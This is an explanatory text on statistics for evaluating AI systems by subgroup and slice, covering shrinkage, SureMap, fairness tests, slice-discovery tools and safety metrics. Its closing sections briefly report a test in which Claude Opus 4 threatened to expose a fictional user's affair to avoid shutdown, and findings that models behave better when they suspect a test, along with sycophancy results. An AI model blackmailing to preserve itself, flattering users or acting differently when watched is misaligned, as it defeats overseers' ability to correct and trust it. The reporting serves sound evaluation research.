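If a system is right about all six patients in a group, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for its accuracy. But a system with a 39% error rate would still get all six right about 5% of the time. Evaluators often leave out groups this small or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide serious failures.

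An evaluator can estimate how large a gap between groups chance could produce in a dataset by shuffling the group labels a thousand times and measuring the gap each time. If 300 of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence that performance differs between the groups. When each person supplies several items, the evaluator should shuffle the labels between people, so that all of a person's items get the same label.

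### Measuring disparity without the noise

The raw gap between the best and worst groups includes both true differences and random error. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) used simulations to test six measures of disparity, including this gap and the average distance from the mean. All six overestimated the true differences, because random error spreads the scores apart. The overestimate is larger for smaller groups. A system's scores can therefore seem to vary more across 40 small language groups than across 15 larger age groups, even when the true variation is the same.

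For the variance between groups, the overestimate has a simple form:

**expected variance of the scores = true variance between groups + average sampling variance**

An evaluator can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the observed variance of the group scores. Suppose 20 groups have 40 items each, and their scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a variance of 64. The sampling variance is 80 × 20 / 40, or 40. That leaves an estimated variance of 24 in the groups' true accuracies, or a standard deviation of about 4.9 points.

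Evaluators can easily misjudge the uncertainty of this estimate. A common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the estimate each time. This resampling adds more random error to what is already in the results, so in the example, the evaluator would have to subtract about 79 from each bootstrap variance instead of 40.

Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. The 95% bootstrap intervals never included zero when the researchers made no correction for sampling error or subtracted it only once. When they subtracted it twice, the intervals included zero more than 99% of the time.

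The correction changed the result in a test on real data, in which a model predicted from census records whether people earned over $50,000 a year. The share of high earners that the model identified seemed to vary by race and by age until the correction was applied, after which the intervals for that variation included zero. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test records, which may have been too few to reveal a difference, so the result doesn't show that the model worked equally well for everyone.

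### Borrowing information from other groups

Results for other groups can improve the estimate for a small one. If a system's accuracy is close to 80% for most groups, a score of 60% on 40 items is probably partly bad luck. Shrinkage allows for this by moving each group's score towards the average:

**shrunk score = average + k × (group's score − average)**

**k = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)**

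Herlihy and colleagues test a version of this formula, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. With the true variance of 24 from the example and an average of 80%, a group that scored 60% would get these estimates:

| Items in the group | Sampling variance | k | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 0.13 | 77.4% |
| 40 | 40 | 0.375 | 72.5% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.86 | 62.9% |

The table uses the same sampling variance formula for every group, assuming 80% accuracy. Shrinkage biases each score towards the average but reduces error overall, at least if the true accuracies follow a bell curve. For groups with 40 items, the typical error falls from 6.3 points to 3.9.

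Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression, which, unlike plain shrinkage, takes into account the characteristics that groups share. Suppose a system's accuracy averages 80%, and is 2 points lower for women, 5 points lower for people over 80 and 3 points lower for Hispanic patients. If these differences are additive, its accuracy for Hispanic women over 80 should be about 70%. The regression also has a term for each combination of characteristics, but a penalty keeps that term near zero unless the data strongly support a larger one. With only six patients in the group, the estimate would probably stay close to 70%.

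Herlihy and colleagues drew test sets of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared estimates from these sets with the results for the full data. Both shrinkage and regression were much more accurate than the raw scores, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. Regression tended to do best on small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones but still included the true value about as often as they should.

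Regression can also test possible explanations for a difference. In the hospital data, the model's accuracy still varied with patients' race, age and gender after the researchers accounted for medical history. They detected no variation in how often the model missed patients who were later readmitted, but the intervals were too wide to show that this rate was the same for every group.

### SureMap

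Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, combine shrinkage with a regression-like model of the groups. Khodak was at Princeton University and his co-authors at Microsoft Research. For groups defined by sex and age, their method treats each group's true accuracy as a sum:

**accuracy = baseline + shared effect + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of the combination**

It then works in four steps:

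1. Calculate each group's raw score and estimate its sampling variance.
2. Assume that each kind of effect follows a bell curve around zero, with its own spread. If the spread for combinations is small, each group's estimate stays close to what its sex and age predict.
3. Choose the spreads that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), a formula that estimates the error of the final scores without setting any data aside.
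4. Calculate the most probable accuracy for each group, given the raw scores and the chosen spreads.

The 20 groups of 40 items show how the third step works in a simple case. Let *a* be the fraction by which each score moves towards 80%. Apart from constants, SURE is:

***a*² × (sum of squared distances from 80% / sampling variance) − 2*a* × number of groups**

The squared distances average 64, so their sum divided by the sampling variance is 20 × 64 / 40, or 32. The formula becomes 32*a*² − 40*a*, which is lowest when *a* is 0.625. Each score therefore keeps 0.375 of its distance from the average, as in the table above. SureMap does the same for several kinds of effect at once.

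Another version of SureMap uses results from other organisations that have tested the same AI model. They need to share only their group averages, the number of items in each group and an estimate of the variance, so they don't have to share individual records.

Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with results for the full data. In one test, they trained a model on Californian census records and measured its accuracy in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, the shared version typically halved the error of the raw scores and did worse in only two of the 50 places. On 20 speech-recognition tasks, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. With results from just one other organisation, it beat every method that used a single organisation's data.

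SureMap's advantage was smaller without shared results. It still beat the other methods on hospital and census data, but it did about as well as ordinary shrinkage on speech recognition. The comparison excluded groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data, so it provides little evidence about the rarest groups.

### When shrinkage hides a failing group

Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap biases its estimates towards less disparity, which can make a system look fairer than it is. This bias does the most harm when the system really does perform differently on one group than on the others.

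Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% on each of 19 groups of 40 items, so its scores on them differ only by chance. On a twentieth group, it gets 20 of 40 items right. If its true accuracy on that group were also 80%, the chance of a score that low or lower would be about 1 in 46,000.

The squared distances from 80% now average (19 × 40 + 900) / 20, or 83. Subtracting the sampling variance of 40 leaves 43, so k is 43/83, or 0.52. The failing group's shrunk score is 80 − 0.52 × 30, or about 64%. With a pass mark of 60%, the group fails on its own score of 50% but passes after shrinkage. If there were 99 ordinary groups instead of 19, the failing group's shrunk score would be about 75%, because one outlier would raise the estimated variance less.

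The formula goes wrong because it assumes the true accuracies follow a bell curve, in which such extreme groups are very rare. Regression can similarly hide a failure if the system works for women and for older people but not for older women.

Evaluators therefore shouldn't rely on shrunk scores alone to show that a system works for everyone. They should also report each group's raw score and interval, and test more items for any group whose score is too low to be explained by chance. In the example, another 160 items would cut the failing group's margin of error from about 15 points to 7. Shrunk scores are more useful for estimating how much accuracy varies across many groups, or for deciding which groups to examine first when none clearly stands out.

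### Giving both groups the same mix of cases

Even with plenty of data, two groups can score differently because one has harder problems. Suppose a benefits office tests a language model on 500 real questions in English and 500 in Spanish. Before seeing the model's answers, caseworkers label each question as simple or complicated:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 400 questions, 90% right | 200 questions, 90% right |
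| Complicated questions | 100 questions, 60% right | 300 questions, 50% right |
| Overall | 84% | 66% |

Standardisation recalculates both overall scores as if the groups had asked the same mix of questions. Of the 1,000 questions, 60% are simple and 40% complicated. With that mix, the scores are:

- English: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%
- Spanish: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

The gap falls from 18 points to 4. Each comparison answers a different question:

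| Comparison | Gap | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 18 points | How much less often do Spanish speakers get a right answer from the service as it is? |
| Standardised scores | 4 points | How much of the gap would remain if both groups asked the same mix of questions? |
| Complicated questions only | 10 points | Where might the model be worse in Spanish? |

The office needs the 18-point figure to judge how well it serves the public, because Spanish speakers get those wrong answers whatever the cause. The developer will learn more from the other two figures. Most of the original gap would disappear if the model got better at complicated questions in both languages, so improving only its Spanish would leave most of it.

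The standardised gap depends on the mix the evaluator chooses. It would be 2 points with the English speakers' mix and 6 points with the Spanish speakers'. In other data, changing the mix could reverse which group scores higher, as in Simpson's paradox.

The 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain it. The 4-point gap has a similar margin and could be zero. The 10-point gap on complicated questions has a margin of about 11 points, so the office would need more of those questions, especially in English, to be sure the model handles them worse in Spanish.

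The labels must also describe the questions, not how well the model answers them. If caseworkers labelled a Spanish question complicated because the model tended to misread it, standardisation would hide the fault that the office wanted to measure.

### Why equal performance is a poor test of fairness

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that equal performance across subpopulations is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data represent the population accurately but reflect real disparities within it. Evaluators often treat equal performance as a sign that a system is fair.

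One example uses Californian census data to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. In the data, 20.0% of Hispanic workers and 50.4% of white workers earn that much. A rule that predicts "no" for everyone would be right for 80% of the Hispanic workers and about 50% of the white workers. Its accuracy differs by 30 percentage points between the two groups, although it is equally useless for both.

A good model has a similar problem, because some people's incomes are easier to predict than others'. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model generally won't perform equally well for groups whose circumstances differ, however much data its developers collect. Developers who insist on equal accuracy might achieve it by making the model worse for one group.

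To work out which differences to expect, they use causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. In the income example, an arrow runs from a person's features, such as education, occupation and working hours, to their income. Groups can then differ in two basic ways:

- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different features, but people with the same features have the same chance of a high income.
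- **Outcome shift:** the groups have the same features, but people with the same features have different chances of a high income, for instance because employers discriminate.

In medicine, the label often causes the inputs, because a disease produces the symptoms that a model uses to detect it. One group may have the disease more often (label shift), the disease may cause different symptoms in different groups (presentation shift), or both may happen together.

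An evaluator can check for covariate shift with a weighted estimate, which works like standardisation. The evaluator gives everyone in the population a weight equal to the probability that someone with their features belongs to the group of interest. The weighted population then has the same mix of features as the group.

Suppose the only feature is whether someone works full-time, the population is 1,000 workers, and 200 of them belong to the group:

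| | Everyone | Members of the group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 600 people, 70% right | 50 people | 50/600 |
| Part-time | 400 people, 90% right | 150 people | 150/400 |

The model is right about 78% of the population. If the population is reweighted so that part-time workers make up three-quarters of it, as they do in the group, the figure rises to 85%. If the model is also right about 85% of the group, working hours explain the group's 7-point advantage. If the model is right about only 80% of the group, its accuracy there is 5 points lower than expected from the group's working hours. An unweighted comparison would miss this shortfall, because 80% is still higher than the population's 78%.

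Checking whether that difference is larger than chance would produce is a test of conditional independence. It tests whether the model's scores and the true outcomes still depend on group membership among people with the same features. The evaluator can also hold other things equal:

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How well does the model perform for each group as things are? |
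| Features | Does group membership still help to predict income once the features are known? |
| Actual income | Does the model do equally well for high earners in every group, and for low earners? |
| The model's score | Do people with the same score have the same chance of a high income in every group? |

The question in the second row assumes that the model itself doesn't use group membership. If it does, the test can show a difference even when group membership doesn't improve predictions of income.

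Pfohl and colleagues compared the income task with one that predicts who has public health insurance. Features explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions for nearly every group. Without them, people with the same score had different rates of public insurance in different groups, though the differences seemed small. A single score cut-off would therefore have corresponded to a slightly different chance of having public insurance in different groups.

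A bad model can look acceptable on these tests. Under covariate shift, a model that ignores both group membership and the useful features performs equally badly for people with similar features in every group, so it passes the test that holds features equal. The evaluator also needs to check whether a better model is possible, perhaps by collecting more data from groups with few records.

The tests can also fail if the data leave people out. If the records omit many high earners from one group, a model can learn to underestimate that group's incomes and still look accurate on those records. To detect this from the records, evaluators must know or assume how people came to be missing.

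The argument against equal performance is weaker for speech recognition, because the gap between Black and white speakers remained when they said the same words. The argument also depends on the assumption that accurate predictions for every group promote fairness, which Pfohl and colleagues say evaluators shouldn't take for granted.

A performance gap between groups can be unacceptable even when another variable explains it. Occupation might fully explain why a model performs worse for one group, but discrimination may have affected who got which job. Herlihy and colleagues make a similar point about gaps with benign causes. If a speech-recognition system makes more errors for one group because their recordings are noisier, those speakers still get worse transcripts. But the developer knows that reducing the noise could help.

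## Finding weak slices that nobody has named

Evaluators can compare only the groups they have labels for, but a system may fail on a kind of case nobody thought to label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Their best-known example is the collapsed-lung classifier that relied on chest drains.

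The X-rays in that dataset had labels for collapsed lungs but not for drains. A radiologist read through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The researchers then labelled the drains in the test set and split the results. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

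| Collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall figure mostly measured how the model did on patients doctors had already treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment.

A slice can also be weak because its cases are subtle or its training labels are wrong. A model for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases. On X-rays of bones and joints, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The dataset's original labels were right for only 60% of those cases, so the model had learned from many wrong labels.

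Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such slices. Experts can list and label more kinds of case in advance, but they may leave out the one that matters. Experts can also look through the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a rare pattern. Or a program can group similar cases and look for groups with many errors. The researchers tried a simple clustering program on the collapsed-lung images. Drains appeared in 17% of its high-error group and 84% of its low-error group, so a person comparing them could have spotted the difference. On the bone and joint X-rays, the same program didn't separate the known types.

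### How slice discovery works

Later tools for slice discovery, the automatic search for weak slices, mostly follow the same procedure:

1. Represent each item in a form that a program can compare, such as a list of attributes or an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for similar items).
2. Group items that are alike and on which the system often fails.
3. Describe each group in words, such as "stop signs in snow".
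4. Find new items that match the description and test the system on them.

How the items are represented largely determines which weak slices a tool can find. If each item has recorded attributes, such as a patient's age band and hospital, a program can search through combinations of them, as Sagadeeva and Boehm's SliceLine (2021) does. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 slices defined by one attribute, 1,125 by two and 15,000 by three. SliceLine scores slices by their size and error rate, and it can skip many of them because a combination can't contain more items or more errors than any of its parts. For example, if only 12 patients came from one hospital and that is too few for a useful slice, SliceLine doesn't need to examine that hospital's patients over 80.

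This kind of search produces exact descriptions, but it can't find the chest drains if nobody recorded them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the attributes developers have data on, and it introduces a method for medical images with missing records.

### Clustering images

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that finds weak slices without recorded attributes. For photographs, the tool uses CLIP, a model that gives a picture and a phrase similar embeddings when the phrase describes the picture. The tool looks for clusters of similar images on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. To name a cluster, it averages the embeddings of the images, subtracts the average for their class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. The subtraction helps the tool describe what is unusual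 about a cluster of bird photographs instead of naming the cluster "bird".

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 problems where they already knew the weak slice. The slices were weak because one type of case was rare, a cue was correlated with the answer, or one type had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the right name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the cause of the weakness.

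Domino missed almost two-thirds of the slices, so if it finds no weak slices, that is only weak evidence that a system has none. For slices caused by a misleading cue, as in the collapsed-lung case, its clustering did worse than sorting the images by true and predicted label.

Many earlier tools used embeddings from inside the classifier under test. For trained photograph classifiers, the share of the top ten images that belonged to the known slice was nearly 15 points lower with these embeddings than with embeddings from a general-purpose model. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason. Training encourages a network to discard variation irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a scanner took the image. Those differences can still cause errors, but they may not show up in the network's embeddings.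 The gap between the two kinds of embeddings was much smaller for slices caused by cues, because a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it.

### Skills for language models

Evaluators of language models often want to know which skill failed, and similar-looking questions can need different skills. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each item requires. It turns the descriptions into embeddings and clusters them, then keeps splitting each cluster until it reaches single items. A language model then names each branch of the resulting tree.

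To find weaknesses, EvalTree starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the accuracy on each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. If a model is good at basic arithmetic operations but bad at abstract algebra, EvalTree keeps going down the tree instead of reporting "algebra" as a weakness. On MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

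Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on items they hadn't used to find the weaknesses, and models did worse on the skills it picked than on those picked by two earlier methods. They also planted ten weaknesses in artificial results, and EvalTree usually recovered them better than the earlier methods did. They then trained a model on new problems aimed at its reported weaknesses. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with problems aimed at mathematics in general, which suggests that the reported weaknesses were useful to a developer.

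A weak slice can also reveal a fault in the test. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. EvalTree found that small models such as Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 on a branch about sensitive communication. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. A developer who treated this branch as a weakness in GPT-4 might have trained it to refuse less.

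Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, take skill labels from worked solutions. GPT-4o solves each item step by step and labels each step with the skill used, from general ("perception") to specific ("treble clef recognition"). The researchers labelled 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks and pooled those that shared a skill, which gave 278 slices of at least 100 items. Many of these slices would have been too small within a single benchmark.

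GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of each other. But Gemini was 18 points ahead of the other two on computing molar mass and 19 points behind on applying constitutional law. Other models judged 94.1% of the skill labels relevant, and the labels were about as reliable when GPT-4o got the answer wrong. However, a skill can be relevant to a question without being the reason a model got it wrong. For example, a model that fails a chemistry question may know how to compute molar mass but misread the diagram.

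Successors from 2026 try to locate the failure more exactly:

- *CRAFT* (2026) clusters the separate criteria for marking each answer instead of whole questions. If a legal answer cites the right statute but misses an exception, only the criterion about the exception counts as a failure.
- *TIDE* (2026) builds its tree from how models behave.
- *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) labels each item's background conditions, task type, solving operations and output constraints, which can show that two benchmarks with different names test much the same thing.

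Benchmark authors can avoid some of this searching by choosing the skills before they write the questions. *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about data recorded over time, such as heart rates or traffic. It defines three skills: choosing the right time scale, finding the relevant moment, and combining evidence from separate periods. The researchers also labelled 100 questions from each of three existing benchmarks. In one, 85 needed evidence from separate periods, compared with 10 in another, so models' totals on those benchmarks could differ because of the mix of skills. On the new benchmark, models with similar totals had different strengths. Labels chosen in advance are more reliable, but they can't reveal a weakness that the benchmark's authors didn't foresee.

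### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A list of failed images is useful only if someone can work out what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on.

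The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 points lower than on that object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
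| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The individual verdicts are also rough, because each was based on only 15 to 40 matching photographs. The result suggests a good tool helps, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were still wrong.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group was easy to describe. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two tools. The way the tools choose photographs may help explain this. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains, in snow or not. Given 100 photographs of trains in snow, it will miss about 30. A tool that looks for similar errors could show 20 of those misses together, and people would conclude that the model fails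 in snow. The group would leave out the 70 or so snowy trains that the model detected, which would show otherwise.

The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two tools. They all wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza for one group, but gave three different explanations for another. Asking several people is therefore an easy way to collect rival explanations, which the evaluator can then test on new items. The study used one image model and everyday objects, so specialists looking at their own data might do better.

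### Two hundred slices and ten false alarms

Even a perfectly described slice may have looked weak only by luck. If a system is equally accurate on 200 slices and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, about ten will look significantly weak. If each slice has 100 items and the true accuracy is 80%, those ten will average about 72%, low enough to look like a real problem.

A held-out half of the items can separate real weaknesses from bad luck. The evaluator searches one half for weak slices, writes down the rule for deciding which items belong to each, and then tests only those slices on the other half. Suppose 10 of the 200 slices really are weak, and the test catches 80% of weak slices each time:

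| | Flagged in the first half | Flagged again in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 190 ordinary slices | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 weak slices | 8 | 6.4 |

The check cuts the share of false alarms among the flagged slices from more than half to about one in fourteen. The second half also gives a fair estimate of how weak each slice is. The false alarms that scored 72% in the first half will average 80% in the second, because the evaluator didn't choose them for their scores there.

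Each test uses only half the items, however, so the procedure misses 3.6 of the 10 weak slices. The evaluator could instead use every item and divide the 5% significance level by 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. But with 200 items per slice and 80% accuracy overall, a slice would have to score about 70% or lower to be flagged, compared with about 75% without the correction.

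That correction works only if the program formed the slices without using the errors. EvalTree builds its tree from the content of the items, so its main problem is the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for this, and suggest allowing for it when choosing the threshold. Domino uses the errors to form its slices, so they will look weak on the same items even if the errors are random, and they always need to be tested on new items.

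The same caution applies to the largest gaps between models. Suppose two models are equally good at everything and disagree on 30 of the 100 items in each slice. Across 278 independent slices, the largest lead by either model would average about 16 points by chance. The slices that Moayeri and colleagues used overlap, and many are larger, so chance would have produced smaller gaps in their data. The 18- and 19-point gaps are still likely overestimates, because they are among the largest of hundreds.

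Their better evidence comes from using the skill scores to choose one of three models for each question. They left that question out when calculating the scores, and this raised overall accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using any one of the models for every question. They also found that each model's skill scores on one language-only benchmark correlated strongly with its skill scores on the others. This is weaker evidence of differences between models, because a skill that is hard for every model would produce the same correlation.

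Results on the held-out half can confirm that a model is weak on a slice, but not that the slice's name identifies the cause. Suppose all the trigonometry problems in a benchmark describe their diagrams in computer code, and a model can't read the code. It will fail the trigonometry problems in both halves. To find the cause, the evaluator needs new trigonometry problems without code, and problems on other topics that do use code. This is the same idea as testing a suspected cue on items where it points to the wrong answer.

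### When 60% is worse than 40%

Raw accuracies can also put slices in the wrong order, because some questions are easier to guess. Suppose a system scores 60% on true-or-false questions and 40% on questions with ten options. A common adjustment measures how far the system got from chance towards a perfect score:

**adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)**

| Slice | Accuracy | Chance | Adjusted score |
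|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Ten options | 40% | 10% | 33% |

The true-or-false slice is the weaker one after adjustment. The evaluator should also compare the system with other systems on the same slice, since a low score may only mean that the questions are hard.

As in the shortcut tests, the number of options is a poor guide to chance accuracy when some answers are more common than others. *InformedXRD* (Friedman, Baggett and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with models that identify a crystal's symmetry from how it scatters X-rays. Guessing the most common symmetries without looking at the data matched the models' overall accuracy. The mix of correct answers also differed between slices, which made their accuracies hard to compare.

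They recommend reporting such a rule's score for each slice, and also shuffling the right answers among the items thousands of times while keeping the system's answers fixed. If the right answer is "no" for 90% of the questions, a system that always answers "no" scores 90% after every shuffle, so its original 90% is no evidence that it read the questions. In their study, the models scored better with the real answers than with shuffled ones, so the models were using the X-ray data even though their overall accuracy was no better than the rule's.

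### Publishing results for each item

Evaluators can't find new slices from an overall score, because regrouping the items requires knowing which ones the system got right. Burnell and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish results for each item. The developer may not think of the slice that matters to a hospital or a school, and outsiders can look for it only if they have those results.

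Stanford publishes almost all the questions and model outputs from HELM, its collection of language-model tests, but Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards secret. Truong and colleagues point out that outsiders can't study the errors on particular SEAL questions or check the results, which matters because Scale AI also supplies training data to model developers.

The strongest reason for secrecy is contamination. Some supporters of full openness accept that risk and would keep adding new questions, but writing good ones is expensive. Privacy is another reason. HELM withholds some medical items to protect patients, and even a table without names can identify someone if it lists a rare combination of age, ethnicity and diagnosis. The marks are easy to share, since 50 models and 1,000 items produce only 50,000 ones and zeros. Full transcripts are much larger, and someone may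 have to remove personal or dangerous details from them.

An evaluator can publish part of the data:

| Published for each item | What outsiders can do | What they can't do, or the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier and each model's mark | Compare models item by item | They can't tell what the difficult items have in common |
| Also topic, length and number of options | Score any combination of these labels | They can't find a slice that the labels don't describe |
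| Also the question and the output | Look for new slices and check the marking | Developers may train on the questions |

A developer that logged the questions during a private test could use the published marks to learn which of its model's answers were right. The evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the marks only after the questions are retired.

For most benchmarks, a good compromise is to publish a random half of the items in full, except any that contain private or dangerous material, and keep the other half secret. Outsiders can search the public half for weak slices and send the evaluator a written description of any they find. The evaluator then labels the matching items in the secret half, without looking at the scores, and reports the system's score on those items. The evaluator should also publish how many descriptions have been tested, because 200 tests on the same secret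 half will produce some false alarms.

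## Judging whether an aggregate metric can support a safety claim

Suppose a developer reports that a model responded safely to 99.5% of 10,000 test prompts. An evaluator splits the 50 failures by type of request and finds that 40 came from one slice of 200 prompts:

| | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak slice | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All other prompts | 9,800 | 10 | 0.1% |
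| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

People might cite the 99.5% in support of three different claims:

- Harm is rare in ordinary use.
- No kind of request that people can easily make defeats the safeguards.
- The system lacks a dangerous ability.

The 99.5% supports the first claim if the test prompts resemble real requests. It can't support the second, because the score on the weak slice contradicts that claim. It isn't evidence for the third either, because a model that refuses to explain how to break into a computer may still be able to explain it.

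### Harm in ordinary use

The weak slice makes up 2% of the test. If its share of real requests is different, so is the failure rate in use:

| Weak slice's share of real requests | Failure rate in use | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | about 1,200 |
| 2% (as in the test) | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 2.1% | about 21,000 |

Developers often fill safety tests with difficult prompts because ordinary ones would reveal few failures. Such tests help find faults but are poor at predicting how often they will occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with simulated deployment at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20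 kinds of misbehaviour.

They compared these forecasts with what happened after release, and with results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts based on ordinary conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Forecasts based on Challenging Prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

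The forecasts of exact rates were rougher, usually within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same from the previous model. The worst forecast was for a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover harm there.

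The opposite mistake is to treat a failure in an extreme test as evidence of what usually happens. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers let models read the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the user's affair, but the researchers had closed off its other options until the harmful one worked best. The result shows that the model could behave this way, but not how often it would in a real office.

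### The same model in a different set-up

The test conditions have to resemble real use too. Many products put a model inside a scaffold, software that organises its work, for example by splitting up a question or having a second copy of the model check the answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and with three scaffolds. The 60,112 scored responses covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refused the right requests.

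The models had an average safety score of 75.9% when tested directly. Two of the scaffolds lowered it by less than a point, but the third, map-reduce, lowered it to 68.6%. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and then combines the answers.

Even that average hides opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the models' combined score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A company that relied on the combined score could have misjudged how map-reduce affected either model.

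The drop under map-reduce doesn't necessarily mean that the models became less safe. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split up a question, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of the score they had lost, but Llama 4 regained nothing.

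In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. These are the shares of answers that were not sycophantic:

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 ranks first on multiple choice, while Opus 4.6 ranks first on written answers. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the written ones, so Gringras treats the gap as a difference in measurement, not in how safe the models are. For a chatbot that writes its own answers, the written-answer score is closer to real use, provided the judge is accurate.

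A scaffold can also raise scores on one stratum while lowering them on another. In the bias benchmark, some passages don't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. Adding a critic that looked for bias raised accuracy on these passages from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that did contain the answer. An evaluator who looked only at the passages without an answer would have recommended the critic.

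Gringras estimates the reliability of one combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether such a score is useless or very reliable. Opus 4.6 also helped build the testing software, so Gringras wants an independent team to repeat the study with a different model. The study didn't cover dangerous abilities or deception.

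### When a model suspects a test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming, reported that covert behaviour was less common when models were aware of being tested. If models do behave better in tests, even a test with the right mix of prompts can underestimate the harm they cause in use.

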